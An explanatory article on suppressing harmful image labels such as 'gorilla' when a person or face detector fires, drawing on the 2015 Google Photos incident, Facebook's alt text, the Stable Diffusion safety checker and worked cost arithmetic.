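# Suppressing a label only when a detector finds a person or face, and the regress of detectors this creates

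## The mislabelled photographs that prompted the rule

Image labelling software attaches words to pictures, so that someone can search a phone's photo library for "beach", for example. Older systems attach single tags, and newer ones often write whole captions. A few of the words are harmless on most pictures but degrading or dangerous on some. One answer is to withhold a listed label, such as the name of an animal, only when a second model finds a person or a face in the same image. The best-known case behind the idea dates from June 2015, when Google's new photo app filed pictures of two Black friends under "Gorillas".

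### From pixels to scores to words

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The labeller, the model that assigns words to the image, takes this grid and produces a number, called a score, for every word in its vocabulary. It computes the scores with a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions with adjustable settings. To train the network, engineers run it on pictures that are already correctly labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the settings until the right label tends to get a high score.

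Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, described the labeller that Google had just launched for searching personal photos. The team began with about 2,000 visual classes, took 5,000 training images for each, and kept the 1,100 classes on which the network was most precise. The training images came from the web, where a flower usually fills the frame, rather than from people's untidy snapshots, but Rosenberg reported that the network coped well with the difference. The gorilla incident happened two years later, in 2015, and the app may have worked somewhat differently by then.

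Google's documentation for ML Kit, a toolkit developers use to add such models to their own apps, gives the scores for one example photograph. The labeller gave "Stadium" a score of 0.92, "Sports" 0.75, "Event" 0.67, "Leisure" 0.60, "Soccer" 0.56, "Net" 0.55 and "Plant" 0.52. The user sees only the labels that score above a threshold. Google sets it at 0.5 unless the developer chooses otherwise, so all seven labels appear. At 0.7, the value in Google's sample code, only "Stadium" and "Sports" remain. A higher threshold removes doubtful labels, but also some good ones.

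A score measures how well the picture matches what the network learned about a word, not how bad it would be to apply that word wrongly.

A labeller picks among hundreds of words for the whole picture, while a face detector only reports whether there is a face and where. According to Google's *Face detection*, another part of the ML Kit documentation, the model returns the coordinates of each face in the image but does not recognise whose face it is. A person detector does the same for whole bodies. The labeller and the detector are usually separate models, and their outputs can conflict. For example, the labeller can give "gorilla" a high score for a photograph in which the detector finds a human face. A conditional rule uses such conflicts by suppressing a label when a detector finds a face or person. The detector whose finding switches on the suppression is called the trigger detector.

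Detectors have scores and thresholds too, and they go wrong in two ways. A miss happens when the detector fails to fire although a person or face is there. A false alarm happens when it fires although there is none. Suppose a face detector with a threshold of 0.5 runs on four photographs:

| Photograph | Score for "face" | Does the detector fire? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend looking into the camera | 0.95 | yes | correct |
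| A friend half turned away in a dark concert hall | 0.40 | no | miss |
| A shop-window mannequin | 0.60 | yes | false alarm |
| An empty beach | 0.02 | no | correct |

The detector scores the mannequin higher than the friend in the dark, so no threshold gets all four photographs right. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 makes it detect both the friend and the mannequin, and raising it to 0.65 makes it detect neither.

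### Google Photos, June 2015

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. On the evening of June 28, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, was scrolling through his pictures when he noticed that the app had begun to sort them by content, as he told WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* lists albums for airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes, cars and a graduation, all apparently correct. But the app had put pictures of Alciné and a friend, both of them Black, in an album titled "Gorillas".

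Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. A search for the word in his library brought up the same friend, and he said this happened only with photos he had taken with her. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social, replied in under two hours and asked for permission to look at the account's data. Zunger then announced a fix that would take a few hours to go live, and the next morning he asked Alciné to check it. *Google Photos Has This Embarrasing Facial Recognition Error* (James W, 2015) reproduces Zunger's tweets about the fix.

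The fix had not fully worked, and two photos still came up under both "Gorilla" and "Gorillas". Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) reprints the exchange that followed. Zunger passed the problem to the team and later reported that the app should no longer be making "piles" with that label. He wrote that searches were "mostly fixed" but could still turn up photos where "we failed to recognize that there was a face there at all".

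USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that Google's first fix was not effective, so the company decided to give no photo the "gorilla" tag. Alciné confirmed to Mashable, in *Google Photos identified two black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), that the label had gone from his app within 15 hours. A search for gorillas still found nothing when The New York Times tried one for *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

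The matter lasted longer than 15 hours for the two people in the pictures. Alcine (2025) wrote in *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent* that he then had to hide his friend's identity for two years, and that he moved from New York to California.

### Did the first fix depend on finding a face?

This may have been a conditional rule that failed. If searches could still return photos in which the software had found no face, then something was presumably holding back the photos in which it had found one. The two leftover photos would also fit this reading if the software had missed the faces in them.

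The evidence is weaker than that, though. Zunger made the remark about faces after the first fix had fallen short and the team had changed something else, since by then the app had stopped making albums with the label at all. He was referring to what was still turning up in search then, and he did not say how the first fix worked or whether the two remaining photos had faces that the software missed. Those photos could have come from an index that had not yet updated. Zunger may also have been explaining why the labeller got them wrong, rather than describing a filter. Ars Technica similarly reported that work remained on cases where the app did not recognise a human face, and it gave no mechanism either.

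The remark suggests that the repair to search relied on finding a face, but how the first fix worked is still unknown. These reports document that Google deleted a label for every image, but they don't establish that it shipped a conditional rule.

Zunger described something close to a conditional rule as a plan. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes him on two longer-term fixes Google was working on. One concerned "words to be careful about in photos of people", and the other was better recognition of dark-skinned faces. In the tweet, he noted that the list of words would depend on the language. PetaPixel's *Google Apologizes After Photos App Autotags Black People as ‘Gorillas’* (2015) paraphrased the plan as making sure that certain words never appear as tags on photos of people. Under either description, software has to determine whether a photo shows people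 before the rule can be applied.

His explanation of the cause also involved faces. He said image recognition had trouble with obscured faces and with different skin tones and lighting, and that Google's software had once tagged people of every race as "dog" for much the same reasons, according to FOX61's *Google rushes to fix software that tagged African Americans as gorillas* (2015). Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology later told The New York Times that the training images included too few photos of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before release for anyone to notice the problem. Both explanations can be true, because bad lighting and hidden faces can make anyone hard to label, and a labeller trained on few examples of dark-skinned people will have more trouble with them under the same conditions.

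### The same word on two photographs

The label "gorilla" is correct for a photograph of a gorilla and helps someone search a large photo library for zoo pictures, but it is a slur on a portrait of a Black woman. Alciné told WNYC that people have long used the word, and others like it, to describe Black people as less than human, a practice he traced back to slavery.

Zunger drew the same distinction when he called the error "ordinary machine learning trouble" that the "history of racism" made particularly bad. He told his critics that tagging white people as lemurs, or babies as seals, would not have been a big deal. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of image tagging, argues more generally that tagging systems do harm when they help to reproduce social hierarchies by casting some groups as inferior to others. The harm therefore depends on the word, the picture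 and the history together, and a list of bad words alone cannot capture it.

Ordinary measures of accuracy don't capture it either, because in a plain count of errors, a woman tagged as a gorilla is one mistake, just like a donkey tagged as a dog. Rosenberg had been pleased in 2013 that the labeller's mistakes were "reasonable", such as the donkey or a banana slug tagged as a snake, because people also confuse things that look alike.

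Flickr had this problem before Google did. In May 2015 the photo site tagged a portrait of a Black man "ape" and "animal", and gave the same tags to a picture of a white woman in face paint, CNN (2015) reported. Flickr corrected both. The same software had tagged photographs of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym", and those tags were still up when CNN wrote. "Jungle gym" is another label that is fine on most pictures, but it is offensive on a photograph of a concentration camp even when nobody is in the frame. A rule that suppresses labels only when a detector finds a person or face would therefore leave some degrading labels in place, even if the detector were perfect.

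### Three remedies

Google chose the simplest remedy, which was to remove the label "gorilla" unconditionally. This prevents the labeller from applying it to a portrait of a person, but also from applying it to a photograph of a gorilla.

The conditional rule withholds the label only when the trigger detector finds a person or a face. It therefore removes the label from the portrait but keeps it on the zoo photograph, provided the detector detects one in the portrait and not in the photograph of the gorilla.

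Engineers can instead improve the labeller by training it on more pictures of the people it gets wrong and testing it more before release. This addresses the source of the error, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned on WNYC that such a system can always make mistakes, and that a machine might need thousands or millions of examples to catch the different kinds.

The conditional rule is attractive because it would keep the useful labels without waiting for a better labeller, but it leaves the labeller unchanged. The portrait still gets a high score for "gorilla", and the word stays off the screen only if another part of the system suppresses it.

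## How a conditional rule is built

The code that suppresses a label can be very short. In the pseudocode below, the labeller and the trigger detector both run on the same image, and a few lines compare and filter their scores.

```
listed = ["gorilla", "ape", "horse", "dog"]
label_threshold = 0.5
person_threshold = 0.5

label_scores = labeller(image)
person_score = trigger_detector(image)

labels = every word whose score in label_scores is above label_threshold
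if person_score > person_threshold:
    remove every word in listed from labels
show labels
```

Suppose the labeller gives a portrait of a woman 0.81 for "gorilla" and 0.66 for "tree", both above the label threshold. The trigger detector gives the portrait 0.93 for "person", so the rule removes "gorilla" and the user sees only "tree". For a photograph of an actual gorilla under a tree, the detector's score is perhaps 0.08, and both labels appear. But a person half turned away in a dark concert hall might score only 0.40, too low to trigger the rule. If the labeller assigns "gorilla" to that photograph, the user will see the label.

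Engineers have to make several decisions that this sketch leaves out before they can turn it into a product. Facebook's automatic alt text from 2016 and the safety checker released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 are documented examples of how companies have made some of these decisions. Both differ from the rule above. In the published descriptions of Facebook's system, each word has its own threshold, but there is no condition about people. The Stable Diffusion checker has a condition, but it withholds whole pictures rather than words.

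### Who writes the list

Alt text is a written description attached to an image, which screen-reading software speaks aloud for blind users. Facebook's software generated it from tags. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Help Blind People ‘See’ Facebook*, by Wu, Pique and Wieland, gave the example "Image may contain three people, smiling, outdoors" at the launch.

*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook chose the words to use as labels. Thirty people went through a random sample of photos and picked out three to ten prominent things in each. Facebook ranked these by frequency, kept the top 200, and used a blocklist to remove 103 of them, leaving 97. The removed words included words for gender, adjectives like "young" and "happy" that depend on context, and things that an algorithm has trouble learning, such as "landmark".

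The team also left out certain animals on purpose, according to Popular Science's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Translate Facebook Photos For The Blind*, which gave Google's gorilla label as an example of what Facebook wanted to avoid. Hanley and colleagues report that the research paper on the system, *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), uses a person tagged "horse" as an example of a harmless word that becomes offensive when applied to the wrong subject.

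All of this is unconditional removal, which is manageable because a team can argue about 97 words one by one. By 2021 the vocabulary had grown to more than 1,200 words and included types of animals, according to Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021). A conditional rule is also harder to write, because the team has to think of bad pairings of words and pictures rather than just bad words. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* concludes that nobody is likely to be able to list all the bad pairings in advance. A team thinking about gorillas would probably not have listed one of its examples, the tag "costume" on a picture of a religious group's wedding clothes.

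Even a list of plain insults is hard to write. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) ran a captioning system called VinVL on 14,560 web images from the Conceptual Captions dataset and searched its captions for demeaning words. They found 7 captions when they counted only words that are demeaning in every sense, 28 when they counted words that are demeaning in their most common sense, and 613 when they counted words that are demeaning in any sense. A filter that matches spellings cannot distinguish between a word's senses, so whoever writes the list has to decide how many of the ambiguous words to include.

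Wang and colleagues also looked for four insults that depend on who is in the picture: calling a Black man a boy, calling a woman a girl, mentioning a weapon that isn't there when the person is Black, and calling a Black person an animal. They found 45 such captions on Conceptual Captions (about one in 320) and 27 on 17,360 pictures from COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs (about one in 640). "Girl" for a woman was the most common kind in both. This may be because the collections contain far fewer pictures of Black people than of women, as they point out. The low totals are therefore weak evidence about how often a captioner would call a Black person an animal.

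Suppressing a list of animal labels doesn't prevent wrong uses of "girl", and adding "girl" to the list would help little, because nearly every correct use of the word is also on a picture of a person. The rule would suppress those too, which amounts to deleting the word. A person detector is a useful trigger only for words that are mostly right when nobody is in the picture. For "girl", the trigger would have to estimate age, which is harder than detecting a person. Hanley and colleagues note that Google removed related words unconditionally in 2020, when its Cloud Vision service stopped returning tags like "man" and "woman" and switched to "person".

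### The whole photograph or part of it

The pseudocode removes a listed word from the whole photograph, so someone who photographs a friend beside a dog loses the label "dog". Engineers can narrow the rule if their software also reports where things are. Many detectors draw a rectangle, called a box, around each thing they find, and the rule can then remove an animal label only where the animal's box overlaps a person's box. Facebook's 2021 system included a detector that predicts both labels and positions. Facebook described using it to tell blind users, for example, that two people were in the centre of a photo and three others were near the edges.

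The rule needs a measure of overlap. One option is to calculate the share of the animal's box that lies inside the person's box and remove the label if that share is above 0.5. When the labeller mistakes a woman for a gorilla, both boxes surround the same body, so the share is close to 1 and the rule removes the label. When a dog stands a metre from its owner, the share is 0 and the label stays. But when a dog sits on its owner's lap, its box can lie entirely inside the owner's box, and then the rule removes a correct label.

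A stricter measure, intersection over union, divides the overlap by the total area that the two boxes cover. If the lap dog's box fills a fifth of its owner's box, the score is 0.2, and the rule keeps "dog". But if the labeller draws its "gorilla" box around just the woman's head and shoulders, and that box also fills a fifth of hers, the score is the same and the rule keeps "gorilla" too.

Narrowing the rule also removes some protection that the whole-image rule provides by accident. Suppose a photograph shows two friends, one in good light and one in deep shadow, and the detector boxes only the first. If the labeller tags the second friend as a gorilla, the whole-image rule still removes the label because the detector found the first friend. The narrower rule leaves the label in place because the gorilla box doesn't overlap the only person box.

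### Deleting the word or demanding a higher score

A conditional rule can be hard, deleting a listed word whenever the trigger fires, or soft, allowing the word but requiring a higher score for it. Wang and colleagues mention a soft rule as a possible remedy for captions, raising the threshold for mentioning animals when the image also depicts people. The threshold for "gorilla" might be 0.5 on most pictures and 0.9 on pictures with a person in them.

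The table compares this soft rule with the two hard ones on six photographs. The scores are invented. The label and person thresholds are both 0.5, and the overlap rule uses the share of the animal's box that lies inside the person's box.

| Photograph | Listed label | Highest person score | Delete from whole image | Delete where boxes overlap | Demand 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portrait of a woman | gorilla 0.81, wrong | 0.93 | withheld | withheld | withheld |
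| Another portrait | gorilla 0.94, wrong | 0.95 | withheld | withheld | shown |
| Visitor to one side of a gorilla | gorilla 0.92, right | 0.97 | withheld | shown | shown |
| Dog on its owner's lap | dog 0.85, right | 0.96 | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Two friends, with the wrong label on the one in shadow | gorilla 0.70, wrong | 0.94, for the other friend | withheld | shown | withheld |
| Friend alone in a dark concert hall | gorilla 0.62, wrong | 0.40 | shown | shown | shown |

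The soft rule keeps the label on the visitor's gorilla, but it also lets through the labeller's most confident mistakes, which is a real weakness. The friend in the concert hall is labelled with the slur under all three rules, because they act only when the detector fires.

Wang and colleagues cite *Automatic Alt-text* for their proposal, but other accounts of Facebook's system describe a simpler method. Hanley and colleagues, who reviewed the paper and Facebook's other public statements, report a minimum confidence of about 80% for most words and up to 98% for a few sensitive ones. Shaomei Wu, who led the project, explained in AccessWorld's *What Facebook Wants You to Know about Automatic Alternative Text* that the software produces candidate tags, such as "pizza", "dog" or "child", and filters them by confidence. Neither account mentions a threshold that rises when the photo contains a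 person. If the thresholds are fixed, a sensitive word needs the same confidence on a picture of an empty field as on a portrait. Facebook's system is therefore good precedent for strict thresholds on risky words, but weaker precedent for making those thresholds depend on whether a person is in the photo.

The accounts also differ on what the percentages measure. At the launch, Facebook's engineers wrote of a minimum *precision* of 0.8, and as much as 0.99 for some words, while Hanley's group and Popular Science write of *confidence*. Confidence is the model's score on one photo, whereas precision is the share of a tag's uses, over many photos, that are correct. If "horse" has a precision of 0.98, then 2 of every 100 photos with that tag don't show a horse, and both could show people.

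### A soft rule in public code

The Stable Diffusion checker is a soft rule. It tests each picture for sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and becomes stricter when the picture also matches one of three "special care" concepts. The code is public in Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py*.

A neural network first turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. The checker also stores an embedding for each concept. It compares the two using cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction. The checker then subtracts that concept's own threshold from the similarity and counts a result above zero as a match.

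The checker tests the three special-care concepts first. A variable called `adjustment` starts at zero, and a special-care match raises it slightly. The checker then computes a score for each of 17 content concepts:

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

The checker flags the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero. Bumblebee, a version of the checker for another programming language, uses plainer names for the two groups, "sensitive" and "unsafe" concepts.

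Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.194 to one content concept, whose threshold is 0.200, and scores lower on the other 16. Its score is 0.194 − 0.200 = −0.006, so it passes. If the picture also matches a special-care concept and the adjustment is 0.01, the score becomes −0.006 + 0.01 = 0.004, and the checker flags it.

The adjustment changes the result only for pictures that score just below the threshold. One user posted the checker's scores for two pictures on Hugging Face, and their highest content scores were −0.033 and −0.023. Neither picture matched a special-care concept, but if both had, an adjustment of 0.01 would have raised those scores to −0.023 and −0.013, and both would still have passed.

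This design handles misses better than the pseudocode, which gives no protection to a person the detector misses. Here, a picture that the special-care test misses still goes through the ordinary filter and loses only the extra 0.01 adjustment. However, that adjustment adds little protection when the test succeeds. A larger one would add more, but according to a comment in the code, raising the value also makes the filter more likely to catch harmless images. The checker is already known for doing this. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, declined to use it for research because of its "high false positive rate", but called it suitable for warning users.

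Publishing the code also left it unclear who writes the list. Boykis (2022) noted that the thresholds come from human judgement, and that the 17 concepts were unclear because the code works with them only as embeddings. Outsiders could see exactly how the filter calculated its scores, but they couldn't simply read the list to see what was missing.

### Where the trigger comes from

The simplest trigger is the labeller's own "person" score, since that label is usually in its vocabulary and the rule then needs no second model. But the same network produces both scores, so whatever made it choose "gorilla" may also have lowered the score for "person". Some labellers also rarely use the word. In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2021) tested commercial taggers on 597 images of people, and Google's gave no tag for a human being to 492 of them.

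The Stable Diffusion checker has a similar dependence because it compares one embedding with both groups of concepts. If the network embeds a picture badly, the special-care test and the content test can both fail.

A separate detector avoids sharing a network with the labeller, but it takes extra computing time, and engineers have to choose what it should detect. Facebook estimated the number of people in a photo by counting faces. That is a reasonable shortcut for a description, but a rule that relies on faces can miss someone walking away from the camera. A whole-body detector could detect that person.

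A separate safety model is also easy to leave out. The same Hugging Face software runs SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, without attaching the checker. A reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms this and explains how users can add the checker.

### When the detector is unsure

A score of 0.40 for "person" leaves a fair chance that someone is there, but the pseudocode still shows the label, so it fails open. Engineers can make it fail closed by lowering `person_threshold` to 0.1, so that listed words appear only when the score makes it fairly certain that the picture has nobody in it. The rule then suppresses the label for the friend in the concert hall, but it also suppresses the correct label for an actual gorilla that scores 0.15 for "person".

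The same choice comes up when the detector crashes or takes too long and returns no score. The programmer has to decide whether a missing score counts as 0, which shows the label, or as 1, which withholds it.

Failing closed helps only when the detector's score reflects some doubt. If a person's face is behind a scarf and the detector returns 0.02, the label appears under both settings.

Facebook preferred to omit a label when its *labeller* was unsure. In interviews with blind users, Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, found that a wrong description is often worse than a missing one. Sighted people can look at the photo and laugh off a bad tag, but blind users can't check it this way. For example, if the software mistakes a small woman for a child, a blind user who knows that the friend has no children might leave an embarrassing comment. Schiller and Farivar were also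 thinking of other companies' systems that had labelled humans as animals.

Leaving out labels can make descriptions less useful, though. When the artist Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through Facebook's system, it described one of President Kennedy in his car moments before the assassination as "Ten people, car". Hanley and colleagues recount that Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, called the feature "famously useless in the blind community". *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* suggests that developers who serve blind users might reasonably accept more wrong tags to avoid leaving social groups out of descriptions, while a social media platform might prefer to drop the tags.

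The sensible setting probably depends on the word, but a single setting for the whole list treats the loss of every label as equal. Withholding "gorilla" from a few zoo pictures is a small loss next to the insult it prevents, while withholding "menorah" whenever a person might be in the frame hides a part of Jewish life from the people who rely on the description.

### Tags and captions

The method described so far works best with tags, because removing one leaves the others intact. "Two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor" is still a good list without "tree", but removing "gorilla" from the caption "A gorilla sits on a bench eating an apple" leaves the sentence without a subject. Facebook chose tags in 2016 because it didn't think automatic captions were accurate enough, and that choice also made filtering easy.

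Wang and colleagues point out that software can often drop an adjective without breaking the grammar, but dropping other words may mean rewriting the sentence. Engineers can intervene when they train the model, while it writes the caption, or after the caption is finished. Blocking a word during writing is simple because a captioner like VinVL produces one word at a time. But if "gorilla" is blocked, the next most probable word may be "chimpanzee".

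Replacing "gorilla" with "person" after the caption is written fixes the caption of the woman on the bench, but it can also make a correct caption false. If the picture shows a real gorilla with a visitor somewhere behind it, the detector correctly finds the visitor, the rule applies, and the caption becomes "A person sits in a cage eating leaves". Suppressing a tag unnecessarily only removes a correct word, whereas this replacement creates a false and degrading statement.

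Filtering earlier in the process doesn't fully solve this. VinVL's vision model gives its language model a set of labels and a set of visual features that carry the same information in another form. If engineers deleted "gorilla" from the labels, the language model might still produce the word from the features.

A captioner can also use nearly any word in the language, so a list of forbidden names doesn't cover everything it might write. If the rule replaces "gorilla" in a longer caption but leaves "in its enclosure", the caption is still insulting.

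Wang and colleagues caution against fixes that target one measurement of a harm unless someone also tests them with other measurements. Suppose a rule deletes every animal name from captions of pictures with people in them. The count of animal names in those captions would fall to zero, and the rule would look like a success. But the caption for the woman on the bench wouldn't mention her. Wang and colleagues count that as demeaning too, because leaving people out of descriptions of their own pictures is a form of dehumanisation.

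## Harmful labels stopped and correct labels lost

A conditional rule stops some harmful labels and throws away some correct ones, and a little arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many of each. Say a service handles N photographs a day, a share p of them show people, and the labeller would put a harmful label on a share h of those. With no rule, users would get N × p × h harmful labels a day. With a conditional rule, they get only the ones on photographs where the trigger detector misses the person:

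harmful labels that remain = N × p × h × m_h

The last term, m_h, is the detector's miss rate on images of people that the labeller would label harmfully. The overall miss rate, m, covers all images of people. m_h is probably higher than m, since the detector may well miss people in the same photographs that the labeller gets wrong.

Suppose a service handles 1 billion photographs a day, half of them show people, and the labeller makes a harmful mistake on one in a million of the photographs that show people. That comes to 1,000,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.000001 = 500 harmful labels a day. The rule leaves 5 of them if m_h is 1% and 100 if m_h is 20%.

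Ordinary tests of a detector measure m, which is almost no help in estimating m_h. The 500 photographs are a tiny part of the 500 million that show people, so a detector that missed all 500 could have nearly the same overall miss rate as one that missed none.

### The correct labels that go with them

Now suppose 5% of the photographs show an animal, and 30% of those also show a person. That makes 50 million animal photographs a day, 15 million of which include a person. If the rule covers every animal name and applies to the whole image, nearly all of those 15 million photographs lose a correct label.

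False alarms add to the loss. If the detector wrongly fires on 2% of the 35 million animal photographs without people, another 700,000 labels disappear. Animals are a likely source of such errors. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports that Amazon's face detector, run on about 1.4 million photographs, mistook many animal faces for human ones in some categories.

The table compares the possible policies, leaving out false alarms and on the assumption that all the harmful labels are animal names. In the last column, each harmful label counts as much as a million lost correct labels, which is another invented number.

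| Policy | Harmful labels shown per day | Correct labels lost per day | Total cost, in lost labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 500 | 0 | 500 million |
| Conditional rule, m_h = 1% | 5 | 15 million | 20 million |
| Conditional rule, m_h = 10% | 50 | 15 million | 65 million |
| Unconditional removal | 0 | 50 million | 50 million |

The conditional rule is better than unconditional removal if the detector misses 1% of the relevant people, and worse if it misses 10%. The two rules break even at 7%, where the 35 harmful labels that remain do as much harm as losing the 35 million correct labels that unconditional removal would take from photographs with no people in them.

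With m_h at 1%, the conditional rule loses about 30,000 correct labels for each harmful one it stops. Deleting the animal names would also stop the remaining 5 harmful labels, but would lose 7 million correct labels for each of them. Having no rule is therefore best if a harmful label is judged a thousand times worse than a lost correct one, and deletion is best if it is judged a billion times worse.

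### How often people and animals share a photograph

Data from real photo collections can replace some of these guesses. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) reports that 54% of the images in COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs, contain a person and 4% contain a dog. Dataset Ninja, a site that catalogues datasets, counts 66,808 COCO images with a person, which is also 54% of the training and validation images. So p = 0.5 is about right for COCO. The 5% for animals is probably low, because birds appear in another 3% of the images.

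The 30% is harder to estimate, since it depends on the animal and on who took the picture. If dogs and people appeared independently in COCO, 54% of its dog photographs would also show a person. Applying that share to all the animals in the example would raise the loss from 15 million labels a day to 27 million.

ImageNet, a collection sorted by the object in the picture, suggests a much smaller loss for some animals. A human face appears in 17% of all its images but in only 1.69% of the bird images and 1.81% of the insect images. If faces were as rare in pictures of every animal as they are in the bird images, a rule triggered by faces would lose about 845,000 labels a day. A rule triggered by whole bodies would lose more, because it would also detect people whose faces don't show.

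Neither collection is much like the photos on a phone. The COCO figures, for example, imply that roughly one dog photograph in eight contains a frisbee. The 30% is still a guess, so an engineer would do better to count the overlap for each label in the service's own photographs.

The overlap matters even more for labels other than animals. In COCO, a person appears in 95% of images with a tie and 99% of those with a tennis racket. Putting such a word on the list is nearly the same as deleting it, as with "girl".

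### When a label is worth the risk

Let B be the value of showing a correct label, C the cost of showing a harmful one, and q the chance that a particular label on a particular photograph is a harmful error. On average, showing the label is worth (1 − q) × B − q × C. Withholding it is worth 0. Showing it is therefore better when

(1 − q) × B > q × C

which rearranges to

q < B / (B + C)

If C is a million times B, the label should appear only if the chance of a harmful error is below 1/1,000,001, or about one in a million.

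This derivation treats every label as either correct or harmful, but most wrong labels are harmless, like "dog" on a donkey. If r is the chance that the label is correct, and a harmless mistake has a value of zero, the condition becomes q × C < r × B. A label that is often harmlessly wrong has less expected benefit, so its expected harm must also be lower to meet the condition.

A tester can't get q from the labeller's score, because a portrait of a person can score as high for "gorilla" as a photo of a gorilla. To be 95% confident that q is below one in a million, the tester would have to check about 3 million randomly drawn labels and find no harmful errors.

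As an easy substitute, the trigger detector divides the uses of a label into a riskier group, where it finds a person, and a safer group, where it doesn't. A conditional rule makes sense for a label if the risk is above the limit in the first group and below it in the second.

### Why "gorilla" and "dog" come out differently

Suppose that each day the labeller would wrongly put "gorilla" on 100 photographs of people and "dog" on another 100. Each day there are also 10,000 photographs of real gorillas and 40 million of real dogs, the latter based on COCO's 4%. As before, 30% of the animal photographs also show a person and m_h is 1%. These numbers are invented, except for COCO's 4%.

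| Label | Does the detector fire? | Correct uses | Harmful uses | Chance that a use is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gorilla | yes | 3,000 | 99 | 1 in 31 |
| gorilla | no | 7,000 | 1 | 1 in 7,000 |
| dog | yes | 12 million | 99 | 1 in 120,000 |
| dog | no | 28 million | 1 | 1 in 28 million |

With a limit of one harmful use in a million, "gorilla" fails both where the detector finds someone and where it finds nobody. Even where it finds nobody, a harmful use is over a hundred times more likely than the limit allows, so the label should be removed altogether. It would pass there only if the detector missed fewer than one in 14,000 of the people whom the labeller mistakes for gorillas.

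The label "dog" is not safe enough to show on photographs where the detector finds a person, and the conditional rule withholds it there. It is safe enough to show on the other 28 million. In this example, the labeller is no better at "dog" than at "gorilla", and the detector is the same. But correct uses of "dog" are so common that the remaining harmful use is a tiny fraction of the total.

The same goes for "horse", or any other common animal. If the rule leaves one harmful use a day, the label needs at least a million correct uses a day on photographs without people, or one photograph in a thousand. The size of the service doesn't change this proportion, since a service ten times as large has ten times as many harmful and correct uses.

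The label "dog" is sometimes applied to photographs of people. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), photographer William Damien describes searching for "dog" in Apple's Photos app and finding a portrait of his late grandmother Anna, a Black woman from Ghana who had lived past 100. The black-and-white picture shows her with her eyes closed and her head on a pillow. Damien had edited it to increase the contrast between her dark skin and her white shirt, and he suspects that this caused the error.

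Damien also often searches for "dog" to find pictures of his wife's late dog Buckeye when she is feeling down. Deleting the word would make those pictures harder to find every time. But the mistake also harms him repeatedly, because the app gave him no way to report it and the portrait will come up in every search for "dog" unless he deletes it. C therefore has to include every time somebody sees the wrong label. A simple button for rejecting a wrong result would lower C without a detector, but it would come too late to prevent the first insult.

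### What Google and Apple did about primates

Google's treatment of primates fits this arithmetic fairly well. After the 2015 incident, it removed the rare label and kept the common ones. *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (Wired, January 2018) reported that the app still couldn't find gorillas, and that Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a photograph, couldn't either.

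The New York Times ran a broader test in 2023, with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos and did well on most other animals, but it returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the collection included all of them. Apple Photos didn't find them either, and its only results for "gorilla" were pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs, which are also primates but look much less like people.

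The other two products failed differently. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals of any kind, so its blank result for gorillas isn't evidence that it blocked gorillas specifically. Amazon Photos returned results for every search, but a search for gorillas returned a range of primates.

A search that finds nothing could mean that the company blocked the word or that the software can't recognise the animal. Google's spokesman, Michael Marconi, confirmed that the company had stopped its app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment, but it is reasonable to infer that it blocked the word too. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, an iPhone owner complained that a search for "monkey" found nothing while a search for "animals" brought up the monkeys.

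If Apple's app still worked that way, removing "monkey" inconvenienced its users less than it seems, because they could find their zoo pictures under "animal". It also protected people less, because the app could still label them "animal". That label on a portrait of a Black man was one of the tags Flickr was criticized for.

Marconi's statement is the B/(B + C) rule without numbers. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, made the same comparison when speaking to the Times. She weighed how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of getting it wrong, and supported removing the label "at least for a while". Neither addressed the conditional rule. A label that does more harm than good when it can appear on every kind of photograph might not do so if it were suppressed whenever a detector found a person. In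 the invented example, it would still do more harm than good, but only because gorillas are so rare there.

### When a single mistake is enough

In the formula, ten harmful labels are ten times as bad as one. Mitchell, however, said that "it only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications", and that with billions of users even very rare errors come to light. If the first public mistake does most of the damage, cutting 500 harmful labels a day to 5 achieves much less than it appears to, because 5 a day is still 1,825 a year. To get below one a year, m_h would have to be under one in 182,500, whereas unconditional removal achieves this immediately.

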